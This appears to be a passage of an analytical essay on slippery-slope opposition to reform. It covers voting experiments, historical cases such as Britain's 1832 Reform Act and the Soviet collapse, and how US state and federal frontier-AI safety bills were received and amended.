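The other half of the players had no middle vote, so nobody could abandon a promising project for fear of the last vote. This rule is better in theory, but groups did worse under it in the laboratory. Their expected earnings were about 14 tokens below what the safe alternative would have paid, compared with 3 tokens below when groups voted at every stage. The middle vote gave groups another chance to drop projects they might later have adopted by mistake, so removing it to protect good reforms from slippery-slope opposition can also protect bad ones.

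These players were students who earned between $10 and $40 and had little time to study the game. A company facing a new law has much more at stake and can pay lawyers and lobbyists to work out what legislators will do next. The students' mistakes are therefore weak evidence about how firms or governments behave, but they make it less safe to assume that ordinary voters will notice a slippery slope on their own.

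### When today's decision is tomorrow's default

A decision can also affect the future by becoming the default for the next vote. Battaglini and Palfrey (2006), in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, tested this with 57 Princeton students. Committees of three divided 60 units each round by choosing between one member's proposal and the previous round's division. A die roll determined whether there would be another round. In four of the five sessions, the chance of another round was 75 percent, which creates the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.75.

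In two sessions that allowed only a few divisions, members voted for the option with the higher immediate payoff in 723 of 751 votes, or 96 percent. Some had to choose between 20 for everyone and a division that gave 30 each to them and one other member and nothing to the third. They took the 30 in 56 of 65 votes, even though they might be the one with nothing a few rounds later.

Players with foresight might have voted the same way, even though these votes look short-sighted. The committee always has 60 units to divide, and no member has a permanent advantage, so each can expect about 20 a round in the long run. Taking 30 now does not lower a member's later payoffs on average, whereas the elite in the basic model falls to 2 and stays there. Battaglini and Palfrey's theory predicts that members will vote for the higher immediate payoff, so we cannot tell from the votes whether they looked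 ahead.

The other three sessions, which allowed any division into whole units, offer weak evidence of foresight. Committees chose equal or nearly equal divisions 43 percent of the time in the session where the chance of another round was 83 percent, but only 10 percent of the time in the two sessions where it was 75 percent. An equal division is worth more to people who expect to play longer, because it makes them less likely to end up with nothing. But the 83 percent session had only 12 players, and voting remained overwhelmingly short-sighted in all three sessions, so any additional caution must have come mainly from members' proposals. Battaglini and Palfrey can explain many of the differences by assuming that people value an extra unit less the more they already have.

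Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, adds a committee member who can block any change to the default. In his theory, policy drifts towards what this member wants, at a speed that depends on the members' patience. His laboratory experiments support the main predictions. Policy can move a long way without anyone gaining new formal power, because each decision becomes the default for the next.

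### Choosing who decides

Few experiments have let people choose the decision rule. Hoffer and Niederjohn, who let groups set their own voting rule, found only one earlier experiment that had done so, and it offered only majority rule and unanimity.

In *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances* (2020), Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra asked subjects to choose between a rule with checks on the executive and one without. Removing the checks could allow a reform that the legislature would otherwise block. Subjects were more likely to weaken the checks when there was gridlock, so they were willing to give up some protection against later abuse to get a reform they wanted now. The theory behind the experiment predicts this choice if the reform is valuable enough, so it needn't be a mistake.

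*Lords and Vassals* (Akerlof, Li and Yeo, 2020) reports an experiment on competition for power. Players who gained some power tended to gain more, and the others accepted handouts from them instead of competing. They may have overlooked where this would lead, but they may also have decided that competing was hopeless.

Some evidence suggests that people take into account their lack of control over a group's decision. *Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) studies how much people want their group to have information before it votes. Information helps a person who decides alone, but in a group it may lead others to choose something she dislikes. When the information was useful to individuals, subjects behaved as the theory predicts. Relative to its value to them individually, they wanted the group to have it more when members disagreed beforehand, and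 less when members would still disagree after receiving it.

On the extension of voting rights, *Does the Threat of Overthrow Discipline the Elites* (Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2022) tests experimentally whether the threat of revolution makes elites share their wealth. That is a different question from whether elites refuse to share power because they fear further reform.

A direct test of the three-regime game would not be hard to run. The first player would have the elite's role and payoffs, and the second would have the middle class's. In half of the groups, the second player could move from the halfway arrangement to democracy, while in the other half no further step would be possible. If first players refused the initial step more often when a further step was possible, the difference in refusal rates would measure slippery-slope opposition.

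Adding the fourth regime from the king's example would show how far ahead players look. A player who ignores the future accepts the first step with either three or four regimes. One who expects the second player to take the highest immediate payoff refuses it in both versions. Only a player who realizes that the second player will hold back for fear of the fourth regime refuses the first step when there are three regimes and accepts it when there are four.

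## Historical cases: reforms refused, reforms that led further and reforms that held

Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, actors in the historical cases had a country or a fortune to lose. But it's easy to find a reform that someone refused and a disaster that might have followed, and that alone proves little. A case supports the theory only if the actor valued the first step, refused it because of the later steps they expected, and would have lost formal or actual power to people who wanted those later steps. If the actor disliked the first step itself, the case is direct-cost opposition. If nobody would have gained power, the fear may have been reasonable, but another mechanism, such as a change in public opinion, would have to explain it.

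Motive is the hardest part to establish. Volokh noted that speakers have reason to warn of a slippery slope even when they simply dislike the first step, so a private letter or an action that required a sacrifice is better evidence than a speech.

### Reforms that rulers refused or withdrew

Acemoglu and Robinson cite the Habsburg and Russian empires as cases where rulers held back industry to protect their own power. Railways and factories would have brought in taxes, and railways would have moved troops faster. But they would also have created rich manufacturers and crowds of urban workers, whose money and numbers are forms of actual power. In a remark historians often quote, the Austrian emperor Francis I supposedly rejected a railway for fear that it would bring revolution into the country. The Russian government restricted new factories in Moscow in 1849, the year after revolutions swept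 Europe.

If Francis really made the remark, it shows that he feared later steps and a shift in power, but not that he wanted what a railway would bring. His conduct also didn't fully match the remark, since he had licensed a horse-drawn railway in 1824. Steam railways between cities were only about five years old when he died in 1835, and his successor licensed a steam line from Vienna the following year.

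Egor Kankrin, the Russian finance minister, argued that railways would waste scarce capital and encourage needless travel. The first reason is direct-cost opposition. Tsar Nicholas I overruled the sceptics and ordered a line from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842, but Russia began a national network only after losing the Crimean War in 1856. In the models, an elite accepts a risky reform when refusing becomes dangerous, and defeat had made it dangerous to go without railways. But defeat also raised the military value of railways, so a government that cared only about cost would have changed its mind too.

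Some African rulers kept their armies weak even when rebels threatened them. In *Persistence of Civil Wars* (2010), Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni explain this as a commitment problem. A government under attack has good reason to want a better army, but an army strong enough to defeat a rebellion is also strong enough to depose the government afterwards, and it cannot credibly promise not to.

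Rulers seldom write down such a motive, but their spending can reveal it. Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone neglected their regular armies and built up separate forces loyal to themselves. Lack of money alone wouldn't explain why they divided their forces this way. Poverty and corruption still explain part of the regular armies' weakness, and governments that expected few foreign invasions had less need of large armies. This case passes the test better than the railways do, although the evidence of motive is indirect.

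Russia's government took a first step toward reform and then reversed course. After mass protests over the parliamentary election of December 2011, Dmitry Medvedev, in his last months as president, made it much easier to register political parties and restored direct elections of regional governors. Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in May 2012. By the end of July, new laws had raised the fines for unauthorized protests, made libel a crime again and required politically active organizations with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". A 2013 law allowed regions to give up direct elections of governors.

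There is no good evidence that Putin ever valued the partial opening of the Medvedev years, so the case fails the first part of the test, even if he wanted to stop the opening before it gave power to people who would demand more. The Carnegie Endowment judges that this liberalization was brief and achieved little, so it is doubtful that a slide had begun. The threat-of-revolution theory fits the dates better, because the government made concessions while crowds were in the streets and withdrew some after the protests weakened.

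### The Soviet Union, 1985–1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted a more open and productive socialism, still led by the Communist Party. He relaxed censorship, and in 1989 voters could choose between candidates for many of the seats in a new national congress. In 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power, and the republics elected new parliaments. Many of these parliaments declared sovereignty or independence, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved.

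The elite in the basic model fears this kind of slide. The elections gave power to people who wanted to go further than Gorbachev did, above all Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters elected president in June 1991. But Gorbachev took the first step, so his reforms are evidence that slopes exist, not that fear of them blocks reform. He may have underestimated the risk, or he may have thought that doing nothing was riskier. Economic growth had been slowing for years, and a fall in oil prices in 1986 cut the country's export earnings. These troubles, along with nationalism in the republics, might have broken up the union even without his reforms.

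The nearest thing to a refusal came on 19 August 1991, when senior officials detained Gorbachev and tried to take control. Several republics were due to sign a treaty the next day that would have transferred much of the central government's power to them. The timing is good evidence that the plotters wanted to stop it. However, they objected to the treaty itself, not only to what might follow it, so this was largely direct-cost opposition. The coup collapsed within three days and hastened the outcome they feared, as most of the remaining republics soon declared independence.

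### Britain's Reform Act of 1832

The British case has much better evidence, because votes, petitions and riots left records in hundreds of places. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) describes the old system, in which England's 244 constituencies elected 489 members of the House of Commons under rules that had hardly changed in two centuries. At most 3 percent of the population could vote. Most of the growing industrial cities had no members of their own, while wealthy patrons effectively chose the members for some nearly empty villages.

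Whig leaders wanted to give seats to the cities and votes to "respectable" property owners, whom they expected to support Whig rule. Tory leaders opposed any reform of Parliament. In March 1831 the Whigs' bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then asked the king to call an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. The Whigs won, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. After riots in the spring of 1832, the king promised to create enough new lords to pass it. The Tory lords gave way to avoid losing their majority in the Lords as well.

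Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. These were the Swing riots, named after the fictitious Captain Swing, whose signature appeared on many of the rioters' threatening letters. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each constituency. They tested whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more reformers (Whigs and the few Radicals) in 1831, taking into account earlier election results and support for reform, the power of patrons, occupations and population.

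Reformers' average share of the seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimated in three ways how much the riots contributed.

| Method | Estimated effect on reformers' share of seats |
|---|---|
| Comparing all constituencies, with statistical controls | 0.47 percentage points for each riot nearby |
| Matching places that had at least two riots nearby with similar places that had one or none | 11 to 16 points |
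| Using only the differences in riots that distance from their starting point predicts | 2.5 points for each riot nearby |

The last method relies on how the riots spread. They began in the village of Sevenoaks in Kent and moved along the roads, so places further away tended to have fewer riots, whatever their politics. Each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks lowered the reformers' share by 2.6 points.

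The smallest estimate implies that the riots raised the share from 42.9 to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the rise, but by their own figures it is closer to two fifths. Estimates from the other methods account for most or all of the rise. The method based on Sevenoaks also assumes that distance from the village affected the election only through the riots, which nobody can test directly. When the analysis includes latitude and longitude, distance no longer predicts the number of riots well enough to give a precise estimate, though the effect remains statistically significant.

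The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The number of riots near a constituency doesn't predict its result in the 1830 election, which came before most of the riots, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no significant effect in 1831. People seem to have responded to violence they saw or heard about locally.

In the model's terms, the riots raised *p*, the risk that refusing would bring something worse, so a voter who feared further reform might still accept the bill. But the rioters were landless labourers, and the Act didn't give them the vote. In the threat-of-revolution model, by contrast, the people who threaten the elite receive power. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor, leaving the poor easier to control.

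In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, a companion study of the vote in March 1831, Aidt and Franck find a smaller role for fear. They compare three reasons why members of the House of Commons might have supported the bill: violent unrest, peaceful campaigning and their own political interests. Urban violence had some influence and rural violence had none, but petitions and public meetings mattered more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their county would gain seats. The bill passed by a single vote, so any of these influences could have decided the outcome.

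Rural riots thus appear to have influenced voters but not their representatives, possibly because most members didn't live in the constituencies they represented. In another analysis, of a series of votes in 1831, Aidt and Franck found suggestive evidence that unrest influenced the Whigs but had no effect on Tory opposition.

### What the opponents feared

Some opponents made explicit slippery-slope arguments. Robert Peel, a leading Tory, told the Commons in 1831 that he was unwilling to open a door he saw no prospect of closing. In a debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Reform Bill for England*, another opponent warned that the Commons would become "the single organ of a universal democracy". In a further speech in UK Parliament's record, an opponent predicted that voters would next demand cuts in public spending, and that members would arrive pledged to make cuts that would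 endanger the country.

These speeches show that the argument was common, but not that it was decisive. The bill abolished many small constituencies, so some of those voting stood to lose their own seats or their influence as patrons. Aidt and Franck scored each constituency from 0 to 2 for patronage and decay, and each additional point lowered the reformers' share of seats in 1831 by about 12 percentage points. These direct losses can therefore explain much of the opposition. A Tory who liked the bill but refused it for fear of the next one would pass the test, but the party's leaders opposed even small reforms.

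The Whigs valued the first step and claimed it would be enough. Grey told the Lords in 1830 that his principle was to reform in order "to preserve, and not to overthrow". After the Act passed, some of its opponents took the same position. In a statement of December 1834 reprinted by The Victorian Web, Peel called the Act "a final and irrevocable settlement".

The pressure for more reform soon returned. According to The Peel Web's *A Disillusioned Whig*, the election of 1837 convinced many liberals that they needed a secret ballot, a wider franchise and elections every three years to get the full benefit of the Act. The Radical member Thomas Wakley proposed further changes that November, including a wider franchise and the ballot. Lord John Russell, who had introduced the original bill, opposed him. *Lord John Russell's "finality" speech* earned him the nickname "Finality Jack". He nevertheless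 introduced new reform bills in the 1850s, which illustrates the commitment problem, since even a sincere promise to stop may not hold when the circumstances of the person who made it change.

### Did 1832 lead to 1867 and 1884?

The opponents' forecast was broadly right, though it took decades to come true. The Act enlarged the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men in 1867, introduced the secret ballot in 1872, and gave the vote to many farm labourers in 1884. It did not give all men the vote until 1918.

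The delay before the next reform matters as much as the direction of reform. Suppose an opponent of the 1832 Reform Act had the elite's payoffs from the basic model (5 under the old system, 7 under the halfway arrangement and 2 afterwards) and knew that the next extension of the vote was 35 years away. He should have accepted the Act if his annual discount factor β was below about 0.974, which means he valued a pound in 35 years at less than 40 pence today. To refuse, he would have had to care about the later outcome mostly for the sake of his children or his class.

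The first Act's contribution to the later ones is also uncertain. Aidt and Franck point out that by the 1860s, reform organizations could lead protests themselves. The Hyde Park riots before the 1867 Act began as a meeting of one such group, the Reform League, and party leaders organized unrest before the 1884 Act. Many of the people demanding the vote in 1867 had not gained it in 1832, so their power came mainly from numbers and organization, not from the first Act. The North German Confederation also introduced votes for all men in 1867, by a very different route. Industrial growth and political competition might eventually have widened the British franchise even without the 1832 Act.

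The slope is clearer for trade policy. The Act gave seats to industrial cities whose manufacturers wanted free trade, and many Tories who defended the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, feared that this had strengthened their opponents. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. The Act had given formal power to people who wanted this particular change, though food shortages and Peel's change of mind also contributed to repeal. Looking only for further franchise reform would miss this effect, which came sooner and could cost landowners a good deal of money.

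### Kings who kept the throne

In the three-regime model, constitutional monarchy lasts for one period and then gives way to democracy. Europe's surviving monarchies seem to contradict this. Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast, in *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, count 42 monarchies among about 193 countries and class 34 of them as constitutional. By their definition, a constitutional monarch is head of state under constitutional rules, but someone else leads the government and answers to elected institutions. Eight of the fifteen most democratic countries in a 2020 ranking were constitutional monarchies. Ginsburg and colleagues conclude that a full slide from absolute monarchy to a republic is not inevitable.

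Their term, however, refers to a different regime from the model's. The Dutch and Swedish kings reign today in democracies where they have no say over policy, so in the model's terms these countries have already gone from constitutional monarchy to democracy. Constitutional monarchy in the older sense, in which the king still chose ministers and influenced laws, mostly disappeared from Europe. The history supports the model's prediction that policy-making power would keep shifting, but not the assumption that the elite loses all its privileges.

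This difference affects whether a king should refuse reform. If he would keep his palaces, income and status under democracy, and values them as highly as absolute rule, he has no reason to resist the first step towards it.

Kings couldn't be sure that sharing power would end so comfortably. In 1905 almost every European state was a monarchy, with France and Switzerland the main exceptions. Only eight monarchies remain today, not counting the smallest states, and several of the others ended in revolution or after defeat in war. Looking only at the monarchies that survived would therefore exaggerate how safe it was to share power.

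The kings who gave up power did not necessarily value the reform either. King William II of the Netherlands accepted a liberal constitution in 1848, as revolution spread through Europe, and joked that he had turned from a conservative into a liberal overnight. His decision fits a high *p* better than it fits a wish for constitutional government.

Ginsburg and colleagues use a simple model of bargaining between a monarch and civilian elites to explain why the monarch may lose power peacefully. The two sides divide a surplus of 1. If they fight, the monarch wins everything with probability *p* (not to be confused with the annual risk from refusing a reform), and each side loses *c*. The monarch prefers peace if his share is at least *p* − *c*, and the elites prefer it if his share is at most *p* + *c*. If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, any share from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the peace. If *p* falls to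 0.1, the range is from 0 to 0.2.

As the monarch weakens, his share can shrink without a war if both sides notice the change. They may fight if they disagree about how weak he is. If he still thinks *p* is 0.5, he demands at least 0.4, while elites who think it is 0.1 will offer no more than 0.2. Gradual, visible decline is therefore safer than a sudden shock, which may help explain why some monarchies gave up their powers over generations while others collapsed.

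The king's survival after losing all his power needs a different explanation. Ginsburg and colleagues argue that a powerless monarch works as "crisis insurance". When two parties fall out so badly that one may try to seize power, a monarch who belongs to neither may be able to broker a settlement. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of such a crisis each year, the monarch can settle half of these crises, and a fight would cost each party 30 percent of a year's surplus. The insurance is then worth 0.75 percent of the surplus to each party a year, and they should keep the monarch if he costs each of them less than that.

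A monarchy can therefore be stable once the politicians who could abolish it find it useful. The three-regime version does not include a final regime like this, in which the old elite has no control but keeps part of its income.

Kuwait also stopped partway, but its halfway arrangement has lasted for decades mainly because the ruler never gave up the power to reverse it. According to Ginsburg and colleagues, the ruler shares power with a parliament but keeps much of the executive power. The emir suspended the parliament in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

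### Background checks for American gun buyers

In April 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate voted on an amendment to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Licensed dealers already had to make such checks. The vote was 54 to 46 in favor, but the amendment needed 60 votes to proceed.

The proposal was popular even among gun owners, more than 80 percent of whom supported checks on all buyers in surveys from early 2013. But a Quinnipiac University poll that April found that nearly half of American voters thought the government could use information from the checks to confiscate legal guns. After the vote, the Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of Americans were disappointed or angry about the result, while 39 percent were relieved or very happy. Some people must have liked background checks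 in principle but welcomed the amendment's defeat.

This gap fits slippery-slope opposition better than most of the older cases, because there is evidence that many people valued the first step. Their reasons for welcoming the defeat are less clear. Some feared a gun register, but others may have disliked details of the amendment or sided with their party.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such warnings are usually the rhetorical move Volokh described. An article in *The New Republic*, also called *Slippery Slope Arguments*, partly agrees but points out that the other side may be pursuing a broader plan one step at a time. If so, defeating background checks means the next fight will be over background checks again, not over whatever comes after them. The article adds that liberals reason the same way when they reject limits on late abortions or small cuts to Social Security increases.

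The amendment banned a federal gun register and made creating one a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Someone who feared only a register and trusted this ban should have accepted the checks. But opponents didn't have to trust it, since a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary law. Their continued resistance therefore doesn't show whether they disliked the checks or doubted that the ban would last.

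The case is also a weak example of a reform that transfers power, because background checks would not have given anyone a new vote on gun laws. Their opponents feared that the records would make confiscation easier, which is the mechanism Volokh described for registration. Although this fear was widespread, the outcome depended heavily on the Senate's rules, because a simple majority supported the amendment. Senators also had reason to listen to gun owners who opposed it strongly enough to vote on that issue alone, and an intense minority like this can defeat a popular reform even if it doesn't expect the reform to lead to further steps.

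### Refusals that left no trace

On 23 February 1830, six months before the Swing riots began, the Commons defeated a proposal by Russell to give seats to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester. If the Tories opposed it for fear of a larger reform, their refusal didn't protect them for long, since the larger reform passed little more than two years later. Accepting Russell's proposal might have calmed the demand for change or encouraged it.

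Many refusals leave even less evidence. A minister may drop a bill after a private conversation, or an adviser may never propose one because he knows the ruler will say no. By contrast, reforms that slide into larger changes become famous. The Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse for decades as a warning, but reforms that made small changes and led no further rarely receive such attention.

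These two gaps in the record can bias conclusions in opposite directions. Suppose that rulers consider 100 reforms. They refuse the 60 that look dangerous, half of which would have led to a slide. They adopt the 40 that look safe, and only 4 of those lead to a slide. Someone who counts the adopted reforms would conclude that 10 percent of reforms lead to a slide, although the figure would have been 34 percent if the rulers had adopted all 100. Now suppose that historians remember all 4 slides but only 4 of the 36 adopted reforms that held. Their readers would conclude that half of all adopted reforms lead to a slide.

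A fair sample would select proposals regardless of outcome. Researchers could list every bill on a given subject that reached a parliament over several decades, passed or failed, and add proposals that appear in cabinet papers but never became bills. For each one, they would record who stood to gain power and what those people already wanted, using only documents written before the outcome. They would then check at fixed times, perhaps 10 and 30 years later, whether a further step had followed.

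Researchers would also need to know how often the further step came without the first one. Close votes could help if many legislatures considered similar bills, because those that passed one by a vote or two would probably resemble those that narrowly rejected one. If the further step came more often where the bill passed, that would be evidence that the bill helped to cause it. This comparison would not show why people opposed the bill. To learn that, they would need private letters, minutes or offers made during negotiations, and above all cases in which an opponent received a credible guarantee against further steps.

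## Early AI safeguards: what the models predict and what has happened

Legislatures publish the bills they reject as well as those they pass, and many of the provisions they drop. American AI legislation therefore provides some of the evidence missing from the historical cases. Since 2024, several states and Congress have considered similar duties for developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Companies, advocates and officials have often made clear which provisions they could accept.

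### A ladder with three rungs

The proposals can be ranked roughly by strictness. Under the mildest, a developer publishes its plan for managing severe risks and reports serious incidents. Under stricter ones, independent auditors check whether the developer follows its plan. Under the strictest, an official can order the developer to stop training, releasing or using a model.

| Rung | Who gains power | What they could do with it |
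|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Legislators, officials and the public learn more | Argue for stricter rules with better evidence |
| Independent audits | Auditors see private records, and an agency may license the auditors | Report hidden problems, or raise the standard for passing an audit |
| Power to stop a model | An official or a court | Decide what happens to a company's main product |

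The elite in the basic model can refuse a reform on its own, but AI companies have no formal veto over American laws. A state bill becomes law if the legislature and the governor agree on it, or if enough legislators override the governor's veto. A federal law normally needs the House, the president and 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority of senators can otherwise keep the debate open indefinitely. AI companies have actual power because they can lobby, fund candidates, sue or threaten to leave, but they have to persuade someone else to refuse a reform.

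The first step also differs from constitutional monarchy, which lets the middle class make a decision it couldn't make before. A law on safety plans gives legislators no new power, since they could already require audits or ban models whenever they had the votes. Published plans can still lead to stricter rules by revealing problems or changing opinion. They can also make the next step easier, because an auditor needs a written plan to check a company against. But formal power shifts only when a law lets an agency write binding rules or issue orders without another vote. The basic model therefore predicts little resistance to a law that only requires publication, and much more to new agencies and stop orders.

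Volokh's inequality shows why a company might resist even the duty to publish. In an invented example, a published plan reassures customers and brings a company $2 million a year, while a stop order would cost it $1 billion a year. The company should oppose the duty if it raises the chance of a stop order by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate a political probability that precisely. When the feared loss is so much larger than the gain, even a slight suspicion that the duty will lead to a stop order is enough reason to oppose it, and critics can't show that the suspicion is wrong.

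Two features of the industry suggest that companies might accept early safeguards. A company that has to raise money every few months may care little about rules that are years away, and the models predict that impatient actors accept a first step. Refusing may also be dangerous, as it was for the elite whose monarchy might collapse. A company may expect a serious accident to bring hasty and severe rules, and some executives think that unregulated AI could harm everyone, including themselves.

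### Four signs

Slippery-slope opposition to a safeguard should leave four signs:

1. The objector finds the step itself tolerable, for example because it already does what the bill would require.
2. It names the later steps that it fears.
3. It objects most to provisions that give other people power, even if they cost little.
4. Its opposition falls when legislators offer a ceiling, meaning a limit on further rules.

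Naming later steps is the weakest evidence, for the reason Volokh gave. A change of position after an amendment is better evidence, especially if the amendment doesn't change the bill's cost.

Companies often object to a "patchwork" of state laws and ask for preemption. A preemptive national law would replace many sets of rules with one, and it would also stop the states from going further, so it is hard to tell from the request whether a company dislikes conflicting rules or fears stricter ones. Legislators could find out by proposing a strict national law. A company worried only about conflicting rules should accept it, but one worried about strictness would prefer fifty different state laws that could never become tougher.

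### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which included safeguards from every rung. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and build in a way to shut a model down completely. A court could then have ordered a developer to use that switch. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this kill switch one of the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it.

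Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to Wiener in July 2024 and offered to support the bill if he amended it. It asked him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to have the bill hold companies responsible for harm after it happened, instead of enforcing detailed rules in advance. In August Wiener removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

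Anthropic's conduct shows three of the signs. It had published a safety plan in 2023, so it could tolerate the first step. It objected strongly to a body that could write further rules, and its opposition weakened once Wiener removed that body. But the amendments also reduced its legal risk, which would have mattered even to a company that gave no thought to later laws.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill and argued that the federal government should set the rules. Yet in 2023, according to CSIS, the company had advocated licensing powerful frontier models, which would let a government refuse a licence. OpenAI may have objected mainly to California as the regulator, or its view of strict rules may have changed since then.

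Newsom, who held a formal veto, used it against SB 1047 in September 2024. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by a trade association of technology companies, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and paid too little attention to risk. In his veto message, Newsom also warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He was criticizing the bill's design, and did not present the bill as the start of something worse. He commissioned a report to guide future legislation, and that report proposed third-party evaluations of models.

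### From SB 53 to Illinois

State legislators then lowered their aims. After the fight over SB 1047, they shifted from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. A state department recommends updates to the law's definitions, but the legislature has to enact them, so the law does not shift formal power.

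New York's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) says this version banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, although it has no whistleblower protections, exempts universities and applies only to models that companies develop or operate at least partly in New York. The signed law also set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, giving officials more power than California's law does.

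The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together because all three rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. They differ most on audits.

| Law | Safety plan | Independent audits | Way to stop a model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Required | Required | Shutdown switch | Vetoed in 2024 |
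| California SB 53 | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use them | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Required | Optional, with the same disclosure | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Required every year from 2028 | None | Enacted in 2026 |

Audits are a useful test because they cost little for a company that spends billions on AI, but they let outsiders see what the company would otherwise keep private. CSIS reports that the audit requirement in the first version of RAISE met "fierce opposition", and it isn't in the signed law. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Companies that accepted publication but fought audits fit the third sign. However, an audit may also harm a company directly, by exposing trade secrets or producing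 evidence for a lawsuit.

CSIS also finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that became law resemble what companies already do. It argues that the industry prefers flexible rules that leave decisions with each company. Both findings are consistent with the industry fearing a loss of control over later decisions, but they would be equally likely if it simply accepts any rule that imposes no burden on it.

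Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. It had also published its own transparency proposal, which legislators at any level of government could adopt. A developer that saw published safety plans as the start of a dangerous slope would be unlikely to propose a law requiring them. It might do so if it expected a stricter law otherwise, but then it would be acting because refusing seemed dangerous.

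The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The phrase allows for further steps, but the institute's report does not treat them as a reason to reject the first.

Two other California proposals concern the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A company that refused certification despite this benefit would probably care more about control than cost, like the mill owner who refuses inspection even when the town pays him. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor, but it would make a later audit requirement easier to carry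 out, much as a gun register makes confiscation easier. Strong opposition to a bill that demands so little would suggest that its opponents fear what could follow it.

### The White House and the states

Utah considered a similar law in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The bill was sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and a state House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, but Fiefia plans to bring it back.

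The White House had no formal say in Utah, and it didn't ask for changes. It called the bill unfixable, which rules out a ceiling along with every other amendment, so this looks like the opposite of the fourth sign. The administration's other actions suggest that it objected to Utah's authority. In its March legislative framework, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws, so it may have been willing to accept some of the same duties from Congress. Schauer would call this an objection to added authority, and Mayo would ask which bad decisions the White House expected from the states.

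The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

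On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have limited state rules without placing any new duties on companies. Later federal proposals combined preemption of state laws with safeguards.

### The federal bargain

The main House proposal began in June 2026 as a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's central exchange would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits, and would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In July the safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three Republican and three Democratic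 sponsors.

| Version | Audits | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, June 2026 | Every six months | Three-year freeze on laws about how companies build models |
| Bill, July 2026 | Every year | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Additional audit duties for AI that helps to build AI | States may keep or pass stricter laws |

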